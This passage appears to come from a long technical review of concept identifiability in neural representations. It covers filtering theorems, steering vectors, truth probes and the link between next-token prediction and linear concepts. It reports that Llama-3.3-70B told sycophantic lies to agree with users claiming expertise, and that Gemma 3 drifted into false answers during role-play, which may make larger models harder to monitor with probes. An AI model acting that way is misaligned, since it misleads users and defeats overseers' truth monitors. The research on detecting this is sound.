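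The researcher doesn't need to know f, the base distribution, the targets or even which concepts each dataset filters on, but the guarantee covers only the valuations. If no dataset filters on lighting, a model may mix it with anything else outside the chosen concepts. The vector a can't be recovered either, because a change of coordinates can alter an atom's direction without altering its readings, as it can for a probe. The theorem also doesn't determine a steering vector, since many movements through the latent space raise redness by 1 and leave the other chosen concepts unchanged.

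### How many datasets does this save?

Rajendran and colleagues compare their count with two others, using the example of 5 concepts in a latent space with 1,000 dimensions:

| Method | Datasets needed | With n = 5 and d_z = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on concepts, using the new theorem | n + 2 | 7 |
| Filter on concepts, using the proof for iVAE | 2n + 1 | 11 |
| Intervene on every latent variable | about d_z | about 1,000 |

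The number drops from 1,000 to 7 mostly because the seven datasets recover less. They give valuations for five concepts and no causal graph, whereas the interventional theorems cover the recovery of all 1,000 variables and how they influence one another. Recovering 1,000 concepts would require 1,002 datasets.

Full causal recovery does not always take so many environments either. When the mixing is linear, their number need only grow logarithmically. Lee and colleagues proved this and add that the rate cannot be improved, because even a researcher who observes every latent variable directly and knows what each intervention targeted would need the number to grow that fast. The contrast between n + 2 and d_z is more informative for nonlinear mixing, which photographs and text require.

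The smaller saving, from 11 datasets to 7, depends on filters that combine concepts. The fourth assumption requires every concept to appear in at least two filters with different targets, so with one concept per filter, five concepts would need ten filtered datasets and the total would again be 11. But combined filters discard more data. If the five concepts are independent with standard Gaussian distributions and σ² = 1, a filter on all five keeps about 5% of the photographs when every target is 1, and about two in a million when every target is 3. The theorem assumes that the researcher knows each distribution exactly, so it gives no bound on the size of the base dataset needed.

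### The proof on a small example

The proof compares each filtered dataset with the base dataset through

L_e(x) = ln p^e(x) − ln p(x),

where p^e is the density of photographs in filtered dataset e. As in the argument for iVAE, the factor for how much f stretches space cancels. Here the base density of the latent variables cancels too, because every filtered density is the base density multiplied by a filter. This is why p can have almost any shape, while the iVAE theorem requires the latent variables to be independent within each environment. With Gaussian noise, only a quadratic in the valuations remains.

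For two concepts and σ² = 1, let z₁ and z₂ be the valuations. The base dataset and three filtered datasets make n + 2 = 4 datasets.

| Filtered dataset | Targets | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concept 1 at 1 | L₁ = −½(z₁ − 1)² + c₁ |
| 2 | Concept 2 at 1 | L₂ = −½(z₂ − 1)² + c₂ |
| 3 | Concept 1 at 3, concept 2 at −1 | L₃ = −½(z₁ − 3)² − ½(z₂ + 1)² + c₃ |

Suppose for now that the researcher knows the targets. She can estimate each log-ratio from the photographs, and each constant is that log-ratio's highest value. If a photograph has z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 0.5, its L₁ is 2 below the maximum. Since ½ · 2² = 2, z₁ must be 2 away from 1, so it is either 3 or −1. Its L₂ is 0.125 below the maximum, so z₂ is 0.5 away from 1, which makes it 0.5 or 1.5 and leaves four possible pairs of values for z₁ and z₂.

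To choose between them, she adds the first two log-ratios and subtracts the third. The squares cancel:

L₁ + L₂ − L₃ = −2z₁ + 2z₂ + constant.

The four candidates give different values of −2z₁ + 2z₂:

| z₁ | z₂ | −2z₁ + 2z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | −5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −3 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 5 |

The photograph gives −5, so its valuations are 3 and 0.5. The check fails when both valuations are equally far from 1. For example, (0, 0) and (2, 2) both give 0. But such photographs have probability zero, and because valuations vary continuously from one photograph to the next, the valuations of nearby photographs determine theirs.

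The weights in this combination, (1, 1, −1), are the v of the fourth assumption. With these weights, the rows of M, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), sum to (0, 0), and the rows of B, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −1), sum to (−2, 2). If dataset 3 had also used a target of 1 for both concepts, the combination would have been constant and could not have separated the candidates.

### Without knowing the filters

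The general proof identifies concepts by counting dimensions, because it has to work without the targets or a list of which concepts each dataset filters on. In a three-dimensional latent space, the photographs where L₁ peaks all have z₁ = 1, so they form a two-dimensional surface. L₂ also peaks on a two-dimensional surface. The sum L₁ + L₂ peaks only where both valuations are fixed, which is a one-dimensional curve, so datasets 1 and 2 must filter on different concepts. L₃ and L₁ + L₃ both peak on a curve too, so adding dataset 1 to dataset 3 fixes no further concept. Dataset 3 therefore already filters on the concept that dataset 1 filters on.

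The researcher can work out the distances between targets from the values of the L functions. Among the photographs where L₂ peaks, L₃ depends only on z₁. Where L₁ peaks too, L₃ is ½(1 − 3)² = 2 below its highest value among those photographs. The two targets for concept 1 must then be 2 apart, since ½ · 2² = 2. The researcher still can't tell where zero is or which direction counts as "more", so the theorem leaves the shift and the sign undetermined. The scale is undetermined too, because she doesn't know σ.

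The proof for iVAE can also handle filters, but it would need five datasets here because it treats each valuation and its square as separate unknowns. The new proof uses the connection between them, so it needs only four. For n concepts, it needs n − 1 fewer datasets than the iVAE proof.

Even n + 2 datasets may be more than necessary. In the example, a researcher who relied on smoothness would need only datasets 1 and 2, since a variable that varies smoothly and is always at the right distance from 1 must be either z₁ or its mirror image. This shortcut does not work when the filters overlap in more complicated ways. Rajendran and colleagues expect that n + 1 datasets suffice under suitable conditions, but think a proof would need more advanced algebra.

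*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same log-ratios underlie several earlier theorems, including results on nonlinear ICA and on interventions. In this framework, an "attribute", such as an environment or an experimental treatment, changes the distribution of the latent variables, which then generate the data. Two models that fit the same data differ by some change of latent coordinates. Proving identifiability means showing that the log-ratios and the model's other assumptions allow only harmless changes.

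They also prove that two models that agree on the observed attributes must agree on new ones exactly when the relation between their log-ratios still holds for the new attributes. For filters, this means that once the researcher has recovered z₁, she can work out what a filter with a target of 2 would select, because its log-ratio is −½(z₁ − 2)² plus a constant. She can then reweight the base photographs to match that filter, without a new dataset having to be collected.

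### Which concepts fit the theorem?

Rajendran and colleagues say their only assumption about the base distribution is that it has a density. But in their proof they search the whole latent space for the peaks of L_e, a ratio that is undefined where the base density is zero. Every combination of valuations must therefore have some chance of occurring in the base dataset. Yi and colleagues state a similar condition explicitly.

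The condition matters for concepts that are correlated. To motivate the fifth assumption, Rajendran and colleagues describe an agent that sees only large red objects and so cannot tell "red" from "large". The assumption requires a dataset that filters on redness but not on size. But such a filter does not help if the base dataset contains no small red objects, since filtering cannot add them. A correlation just short of perfect is acceptable in theory, but hardly in practice. If colour and size each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, an object whose colour exceeds its size by 1 is seven standard deviations from the average, and few datasets would contain one.

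Linear independence limits the number of concepts to the number of dimensions. A space with 768 dimensions can have at most 768 atoms, whereas sparse autoencoders often learn tens of thousands of features. Even a researcher who wants only five concepts may be unable to ignore the rest, because of superposition. In the earlier example of three concepts in two dimensions, the activation (1, 1) could come from the third concept alone or from the other two together. No weighted sum of its entries can distinguish these cases, so a filter on the third concept's actual presence would not have the form that the theorem assumes. If f maps the three strengths to the activation, the first assumption fails too.

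Assuming Gaussian noise simplifies the algebra, but it also determines the scale on which the theorem recovers a concept. For example, a collector might judge the redness of pale objects more precisely than that of dark red ones. If her errors have constant variance only on a logarithmic scale, the theorem recovers the logarithm of redness. Rajendran and colleagues expect similar results for other kinds of noise, with modified proofs, but the researcher would still have to assume something about how people make mistakes.

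In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) object that assumptions such as linearity may limit how well a theory explains why concept learning succeeds in practice. Their theorem uses classes of observations instead of noisy filters. For example, photographs of sharks might involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and photographs of turtles "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes can separate "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's concepts, though not from each other. With enough different classes, every concept that varies between classes is identifiable without a linear or Gaussian assumption.

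Each concept is then identifiable only up to an invertible function of itself, so a method may again recover the cube of redness instead of redness. Zheng and colleagues also assume that these concepts are independent within each class, which Rajendran and colleagues do not. The assumption fails if, for example, bigger sharks are also sleeker. But Zheng and colleagues can still guarantee that some concepts are identifiable when the classes are too similar to separate the others, which makes their result easier to apply to messy data.

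### Where the two routes meet

Linearity is a weaker assumption in the theorem than in a neural network. Since f can be almost any smooth map, a researcher can often choose latent variables that make a concept linear. If redness is z₁ + z₂², she can replace z₁ with u₁ = z₁ + z₂² and keep z₂. This change is invertible and makes redness a latent variable. When an analyst examines a trained model, the activations are already fixed, so whether redness is linear in them is an empirical question.

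The theorem therefore connects the two routes only if a foundation model's activations match the latent space up to a linear map. A linear probe can then read the concepts from the activations, and two such models will give valuations that agree up to scale and shift. The theorem does not prove that training produces such activations. Rajendran and colleagues argue that the training data of large language models is diverse enough for the core assumptions to hold approximately, but a model that predicts the next word never receives separate datasets with Gaussian filters and is not required to reproduce their log-ratios.

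The recovered concepts get their human meaning from the person who filters the data. The first section showed that colour and size fit Gaussian data no better than the rotated pair U₁ and U₂. Selecting photographs by redness distinguishes the two pairs, because neither U₁ nor U₂ alone can account for a filter that depends only on colour. But a collector who selected photographs by U₁, redness plus largeness, would meet the theorem's conditions equally well and recover U₁. The recovered concept also reflects what the collector responded to, even if she intended something else. If she consistently mistakes bright lighting for redness, the recovered "redness" will partly measure lighting.

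A researcher who filters instead of intervening gives up the causal graph. Rajendran and colleagues don't treat concepts as variables in such a graph, though they allow that concepts may sometimes coincide with causal variables. In that case, recovering the valuations leaves an ordinary problem of causal inference from observational data, which is much easier than recovering latent causes but still hard. In the berry example, the researcher would know every berry's size and colour and see that the larger ones are redder. She would still need an experiment or further causal assumptions to find out whether watering would redden them.

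## Does the shared definition hold up on synthetic data, image embeddings and language models?

Rajendran and colleagues followed their theorem with three experiments. The first used artificial data that met the theorem's assumptions, and the second used a pretrained image model that roughly resembles the theory's setting. The third used a language model, and for this one they had to assume that the concept of truth is linear.

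### Artificial data

The theorem shows that the datasets determine the concepts, but training might still fail to find them. To check this, Rajendran and colleagues drew latent values from a random mixture of three Gaussian distributions and passed them through either a linear map or a small neural network. For n concepts, they made n + 1 filtered datasets of 5,000 samples each.

Their method adapts the classifier that Buchholz and colleagues had built for interventions. A network h turns each sample x into n numbers. For each filtered dataset e, a last layer combines them into the estimated log-odds that x came from that dataset and not from the base dataset:

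g_e(x) = α_e − Σₖ βₖᵉ·hₖ(x)² + Σₖ γₖᵉ·hₖ(x).

All the classifiers share h, but each has its own α, β and γ. If a dataset filters on one concept with target 3 and noise variance 1, the true log-ratio is −½(z − 3)² plus a constant, which expands to −½z² + 3z plus another constant. A classifier can match it exactly with h(x) = z, β = ½ and γ = 3, or with h(x) = z/2, β = 2 and γ = 6. The theorem allows this ambiguity of scale.

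These are the averages over five runs. A perfect score would be 1 on both measures.

| Concepts | Latent dimensions | R², linear mixing | R², nonlinear | MCC, linear mixing | MCC, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
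| 4 | 25 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The method mostly worked, and with 25 latent dimensions it used only six datasets, including the base. But R² was often higher than MCC, which suggests that the learned variables contained the concepts without fully separating them. The scores also fell as the latent space grew, and in the hardest setting they varied a lot between runs (by ±0.15 for MCC). These results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes unlimited data. It requires the same number of datasets for 8 dimensions as for 25, but a larger latent space may need more samples in each dataset. The experiments kept the number of samples per dataset fixed.

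### Image embeddings from CLIP

Rajendran and colleagues point out that the captions in CLIP's training data act as rough filters. Images captioned "a dog" resemble one filtered dataset, and those captioned "a red flower" resemble another, filtered by two concepts.

The researchers tested two CLIP models with different architectures on 3d-Shapes, a collection of artificial scenes with six known properties: the object's shape and scale, the orientation of the scene, and the hues of the floor, wall and object. The four shapes make six pairs, and for each pair the researchers trained a classifier on CLIP's embeddings to tell the two shapes apart. They flipped any weight vectors that pointed the opposite way, then averaged all six to get the concept vector for shape. A new image's valuation is the dot product of its embedding with this vector.

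If shape is a linear concept, all cubes should have about the same valuation and so lie near one plane, with balls near a parallel plane. The held-out images showed this pattern in both models. Scale and orientation also lined up well with single directions, although the orientation vector measured only how far the scene was turned, not whether it was turned left or right. Hue fitted less well, and Rajendran and colleagues suggest this is because a colour usually takes at least two numbers to describe.

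The theorem also predicts that two models that fit the same datasets will give valuations related by a constant factor and a shift, so their correlation should be 1 or −1. The correlation between the two CLIP models' valuations was 0.95 for shape, 0.83 to 0.86 for the three hues, −0.70 for orientation and 0.53 for scale. The result for shape is close to the prediction, but for scale, one model's valuations explain only about 28% of the variance in the other's.

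Even the high correlations are modest evidence, because the researchers used the same labels to find the concept vectors in both models. Two accurate shape classifiers will tend to agree about which images show cubes, whether or not the theorem applies to them. A stricter test would compare the models' valuations for different images of the same shape. Rajendran and colleagues say the results do not explain CLIP's behaviour, since its training objective differs from the one in their theory.

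### Steering a language model towards the truth

The third experiment builds on inference-time intervention (ITI), a technique that Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make a finished language model answer more truthfully. Each layer of such a model contains several attention heads, components that gather information from earlier words. ITI changes the activations of some of these heads in four steps:

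1. Pair each question with true and false answers, run the pairs through the model, and record every head's activation at the last word.
2. Train a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and keep the heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones. This gives a steering vector θ.
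4. While the model writes a new answer, add α·σ·θ to the head's activation at every step, where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ and α sets the strength.

Rajendran and colleagues use their definition to explain why the third step averages over many pairs. Suppose the first entry of an activation measures truth and the second measures formality. Three pairs of answers might give the differences (2, 1.5), (2, −1) and (2, −0.5). Any one of these differences would change the text's formality as well as its truth, but their average, (2, 0), would change only its truth. If the unrelated differences are independent and centred on zero, averaging 100 pairs reduces them to about a tenth of their usual size.

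The argument fails when true and false answers also differ consistently in some other way. If the true answers are always more formal, for example, the differences might be (2, 1.5), (2, 1) and (2, 0.5). Their average is (2, 1), which still includes the difference in formality, and adding more pairs of the same kind will not remove it. Rajendran and colleagues present the argument only as a heuristic.

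They then extend it. If every difference changes truth by the same amount, so does any weighted average of the differences, which leaves the weights free to depend on the question. Rajendran and colleagues give more weight to pairs whose questions resemble the new one, in the hope of leaving the concepts that matter for that question unchanged. A separate model turns each question q into a vector λ(q), and the dot product of two such vectors measures their similarity. For a new question x, the steering vector is

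η(x) = Σᵢ ⟨λ(x), λ(qᵢ)⟩·dᵢ = M·λ(x), where M = Σᵢ dᵢ·λ(qᵢ)ᵀ

and dᵢ is the difference for pair i. The researchers call M a steering matrix. They need to compute it only once, so the method adds little work when the model answers questions. The disadvantage is that uneven weights cancel less of the unrelated variation. If ten similar pairs out of 100 receive nearly all the weight, about a third of that variation remains instead of a tenth.

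Rajendran and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about conspiracies, logical falsehoods and other things that people often get wrong. They also measured how much each intervention disturbed the model on ordinary web text, using KL divergence, which measures how far the next-word probabilities moved from those of the unmodified model.

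| Intervention | Accuracy | Loss on web text | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Direction found without labels | 26.2% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Weights of the probe | 27.0% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Difference between averages (ITI) | 28.8% | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5% | 2.61 | 0.41 |

The steering matrix scored 0.7 percentage points higher than ordinary ITI, a difference of about six questions. Its score varied by ±2 points over three runs, so the gain could easily be chance. It also changed the model more, with a loss of 2.61 (a perplexity of 13.6), compared with perplexities of 11.1 for ITI and 8.7 for the unmodified model. The table therefore can't show which method is better when both change the model by the same amount. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

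The LLaMA experiment does not test the theorem either, because Rajendran and colleagues assume that the model's activations already match the latent space up to a linear map and that truth is linear in them. The vector could raise the TruthfulQA score even if both assumptions were only roughly true. Li and colleagues had found signs that one direction is not enough to capture truth. After they removed the truth direction from their most informative attention head, a second probe at right angles to the first could still distinguish true answers from false ones. Rajendran and colleagues take this to mean that truth is a concept with several dimensions, which their definition allows.

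A direct test on a language model would filter texts for a concept at several known levels and check whether the log-ratios have the predicted quadratic form. The later framework of Yi and colleagues suggests also predicting what a new filter would select, then collecting that dataset to check the prediction.

### One direction for truth, or many?

LLaMA-7B is now several generations old. Studies of newer open models have mostly found that a probe for truth works well on statements like those in its training data, but less reliably on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred between tasks that involve recalling facts, but not between tasks in general. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every language model has a truth direction.

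Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested when transfer fails. They used the same ranking score as AxBench, on which guessing gives 0.5. In early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" scored near 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". It ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, presumably because it had learned a mixture of truth and sentence form. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

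Probes trained on easier statements failed on harder ones, even in later layers. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was there, but in a different direction. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the effect. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the best truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one without the question. They tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

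Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that these failures do not prove that a general truth direction is missing. Using Llama-3.3-70B, they trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction. These probes transferred well to one another's data but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. Training on the narrower datasets had not singled out that direction because other directions worked equally well on them.

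Ying and colleagues then separated general from specialised directions. They trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this several times. The first five directions were accurate across the different kinds of truth. After removing the shared directions, they could still find others that were accurate for one kind of truth but close to guessing on the rest. "Truth" is therefore a poor candidate for a single atom, in Rajendran and colleagues' terms, and looks more like several overlapping concepts.

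The same study supports another part of the theory. The ordinary angle between two probes predicted only moderately well whether one would work on the other's data (R² = 0.56). A version of the cosine that takes the spread of the activations into account predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98):

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This formula is the correlation between the two probes' readings, which, unlike the angle between them, does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

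### Truth directions during a conversation

A direction can also stop tracking truth partway through a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from false answers to general yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which the model took on a role, such as a conscious being or a spiritual guide. By the end, the probe still classified answers to general questions correctly, but on questions about the topic of the conversation it scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

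The model's own answers had also changed, from 78% correct on the questions about chakras at the start to none correct after the conversation on that topic. One explanation is that the direction represents what the current role would assert, which matches the truth in ordinary text. The fifth assumption of the theorem rules out this kind of confusion by requiring data in which one concept appears without the other. Lampinen and colleagues had included some such data, using prompts that asked for the opposite of the real answer, but the probe still failed on other kinds of role-play. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so larger models may be harder to monitor in this way. The study covers only a few conversations.

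### How reliable is an averaged steering vector?

Detecting truth and steering towards it can require different directions. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions and measured the odds of the right answer against a wrong one. Most directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds slightly, by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend that a probe can detect but the model does not use. The test also favoured the specialised directions, because it used only factual questions, whereas the general direction also reflects sycophancy.

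Steering is unreliable for many behaviours besides truthfulness. Earlier work had shown that steering vectors computed as averaged differences often help on average, but have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun studied these vectors on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector.

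This result tests the averaging argument more closely than the TruthfulQA scores do. Braun concludes that steering fails when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. If the disagreement between pairs were only unrelated variation, averaging enough pairs would cancel it and leave a vector that works for every input. Braun's thesis used Llama-2-7B-Chat, another old model, but Lampinen and colleagues report a related problem in Gemma 3, where the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A steering matrix can adapt its vector to the question, but if the question is its only input, it would not adjust for changes caused by the earlier conversation.

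## Why would a model trained only to predict contain human concepts?

The theory behind the steering experiments assumes that a language model's activations already match the latent variables up to a linear map. But in pretraining, the model learns only to predict the next token, so we need to explain how prediction alone could produce such activations. A first step is to find out how much two models' representations of text can differ when their predictions are the same.

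### Same predictions, linearly related representations

To predict the next word, a language model computes a vector f(x) for the context x just before its output, and compares it with a stored vector g(y) for each candidate word y:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all candidate words y′. Changing the coordinates of both sets of vectors with an invertible matrix, as in the first section, leaves these probabilities the same. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that, under one condition, the context vectors of two models with the same predictions can differ only by such a linear map.

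Their proof compares two candidate words, A and B. The sum cancels when we divide one probability by the other, and taking logarithms gives

ln p(A|x) − ln p(B|x) = f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)).

A second model with the same predictions, but with its own vectors f′ and g′, must give the same number. If the context vectors have M entries, we can choose M pairs of words and put the differences between their vectors into the columns of a matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then

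L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x).

The matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every context. For example, in two dimensions, suppose the word differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model and (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the second. A context with log-ratios 4 and 3 then has the vector (4, 3) in the first model and (2, 1) in the second. In general, a context with the vector (f₁, f₂) in the first model has the vector (f₁/2, f₂ − f₁/2) in the second.

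The last step works only if L and L′ are invertible. This diversity condition requires at least M + 1 words whose vectors differ in enough independent directions. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so there are plenty of words to choose from.

The theorem implies that if a weighted sum of the first model's activations tracks sentiment, some weighted sum of the second model's activations gives exactly the same values. To test whether real models come close to this, Roeder and colleagues ran four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found the weighted sums of activations that correlated best between models. The correlations were much stronger in the last layers, which the theorem covers, than in three earlier layers. In small image models, the similarity also rose with more training data and wider networks.

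### Properties that all equivalent models share

The diversity condition fails if the word vectors leave part of the space unused. For example, if every word vector has a zero in its third entry, the third entry of f(x) never affects a prediction, so another model could have any value there and still make the same predictions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. It proves that two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts of their representations that affect predictions are related by a suitable linear map.

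Some linear properties are therefore determined by a model's predictions rather than its particular weights. For example, suppose we add the question "Is the text written in English?" to the end of a text. In some models, a linear probe on the representation of the text without the question can compute the probability that the model would answer "yes". If one model has this property because of the part of its representation that affects predictions, every model with the same predictions has it too.

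Parallel word vectors have a similar explanation. Within the part that matters, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when some constant β satisfies

ln [p(easy|x) / p(easiest|x)] = β · ln [p(lucky|x) / p(luckiest|x)]

for every context x. In other words, contexts that favour the superlative of one adjective favour that of the other by a proportional amount. The equation doesn't mention meaning, and two pairs of random strings could satisfy it as well. If meaningful pairs satisfy it more often, this is presumably because human writing has such regularities.

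Outside the part of a representation that affects predictions, vectors that are parallel in one model need not be parallel in another model that makes the same predictions. But researchers often see parallel vectors when they plot whole representations. Marconato and colleagues infer that something besides the predictions, such as the choice of dimensions or the training algorithm, must favour these arrangements. Their theorem shows only that models with the same predictions either all have a linear property or all lack it, and does not explain why any of them should have it.

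### Concepts as hidden causes of text

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to answer that question with a model of how people produce text. A combination of concept values c, such as (sports, past tense, positive), generates both the context x and the next word y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(c) · p(x|c) · p(y|c),

where the sum runs over all combinations. Unlike the variables in Rajendran and colleagues' theory, the concepts and the text are discrete, and different combinations can produce the same text. The concepts may influence one another in any way. The main result is that a model that predicts optimally has the representation

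f(x) ≈ A·[ln p(c|x)] + b,

where the brackets contain a list with one entry for every combination, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector.

The simplest case has one binary concept, the language of a text. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of English words and "le" 2% of French words, and neither occurs in the other language. If the context makes English probable to degree p, the next word is "the" with probability 0.05p and "le" with probability 0.02(1 − p), so

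ln [p(the|x) / p(le|x)] = ln [p / (1 − p)] + 0.92.

The first term on the right is the log-odds of English. If f(x) is a single number and the vectors for "the" and "le" differ by 1, f(x) equals this log-ratio. f(x) is then 0.92 when the probability of English is 50%, 3.11 at 90% and 5.51 at 99%.

This explains several linear phenomena. A probe that subtracts 0.92 and applies σ recovers p exactly. Adding 2.2 to the representation multiplies the odds of English by 9, as a steering vector should. With other concepts present, changing only the language would ideally shift the representation in the same direction whatever the topic.

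### Four conditions and a remainder

The general proof uses Bayes' theorem, which for any combination c gives

ln p(y|x) = ln p(c|x) + ln p(y|c) − ln p(c|x, y).

Liu and colleagues average this over all combinations, weighting each by p(c|y), and then subtract the result for one word from the result for another:

f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = Σ [p(c|y₁) − p(c|y₀)]·ln p(c|x) + constant − remainder.

The sum is linear in the log-probabilities, as the theorem requires. The remainder collects the terms with ln p(c|x, y). Four conditions are meant to turn this equation into the theorem:

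| Condition | What it requires | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Enough words with independent vector differences | Makes it possible to solve for f(x) |
| Near-invertibility | The context and next word together identify the combination, except for a small probability ε | Lets the concepts be inferred from text |
| Total variation | Any two of the chosen words suggest nearly the same probabilities for the combinations | Limits one part of the remainder |
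| Coverage | In a given context, swapping one chosen word for another changes each ln p(c\|x, y) by at most δ | Limits the other part |

The total variation distance TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between p(c|y₁) and p(c|y₀). The proof bounds the remainder by roughly 2·TV·|ln ε| + δ. For this bound to approach zero, TV must shrink faster than |ln ε| grows, and δ must approach zero.

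"The" and "le" violate the third and fourth conditions as badly as possible, yet the result for them is exact, because each word reveals the language completely. Most words only lean towards a concept. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, "film" is equally common in positive and negative ones, and "bright" is 1.5 times as common in the positive ones. Then 60% of the occurrences of "bright" are in positive reviews, and TV is 0.1. The linear term predicts that the log-ratio of "bright" to "film" will rise by 0.1 for each unit of log-odds. The exact value follows from the frequencies:

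| Probability that the review is positive | Log-odds | Rise according to the linear term | Exact rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

The log-ratio stops rising once the sentiment is clear, because even in a review that is certainly positive, "bright" is only 1.2 times as common as in an average review. This is a weakness in the theorem, which concerns cases where the text leaves little doubt. Choosing words with a smaller TV reduces both the remainder and the linear term. If 50.1% of the occurrences of "bright" were in positive reviews, the two values at 99% would be 0.0046 and 0.0020, which still differ by more than a factor of two. The bound therefore does not show that the remainder is small compared with the concept term.

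The argument is most convincing for concepts that some words reveal almost completely, such as the language of a text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the total variation condition is hard to verify in practice and suggest that a more general one might replace it.

### Tests on simulated data and language models

In simulations, Liu and colleagues generated binary data from binary concepts linked by random causal graphs. They trained a small network to predict one hidden variable from the others, then used a linear classifier to read the concepts from the network's representation. With three concepts, the classifier's accuracy improved as the network was given more variables, which made the concepts easier to infer. Linear classification also worked with four to eight concepts and with graphs of different densities.

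For a trained language model, nobody knows the true concepts or their probabilities, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theorem. The average difference between word pairs such as "actor" and "actress" should line up with a probe for the same concept, but not with probes for other concepts. They used 27 concepts, each with 4 to 228 word pairs. After scaling the vectors, they multiplied each average difference by each probe. If the theorem holds, the resulting table should approximate an identity matrix, with values near 1 on the diagonal and lower values elsewhere.

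Liu and colleagues report this pattern in Pythia, Llama-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 models. It persisted when they computed the differences from half of the word pairs and trained the probes on the other half. A comparison with shuffled labels indicated that the alignment was not due to chance.

The low values off the diagonal are weak evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. These concepts cannot produce an exact identity matrix, because they include the changes from "add" to "adding", from "adding" to "adds" and from "add" to "adds". For the same verbs, the third difference is the sum of the first two, so a probe that responds to the third must respond to at least one of the others. Most of the concepts also concern grammar, spelling or translation, so the test provides little evidence about broader concepts such as honesty.

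Liu and colleagues used the same probes to evaluate four designs of sparse autoencoder, each with 32,768 features. For each concept, they found the feature that correlated best with the probe's estimate. The average correlation for each design was between 0.69 and 0.77 on Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B. In the larger model, the best design's correlations ranged from 0.51 for the relation between a thing and its part ("bus" and "seats") to 0.995 for pronouns and their possessives ("he" and "his"). But the pronoun result comes from only four word pairs, and with so many features, one could match them by chance.

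### When predictions are only nearly equal

The theorems assume that two models' predictions match exactly, or that a model has learned the true probabilities, but trained models only come close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that a small KL divergence between two models' predicted distributions does not guarantee that their representations are similar (*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*).

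To see why, imagine two image classifiers with two-dimensional representations:

| Label | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

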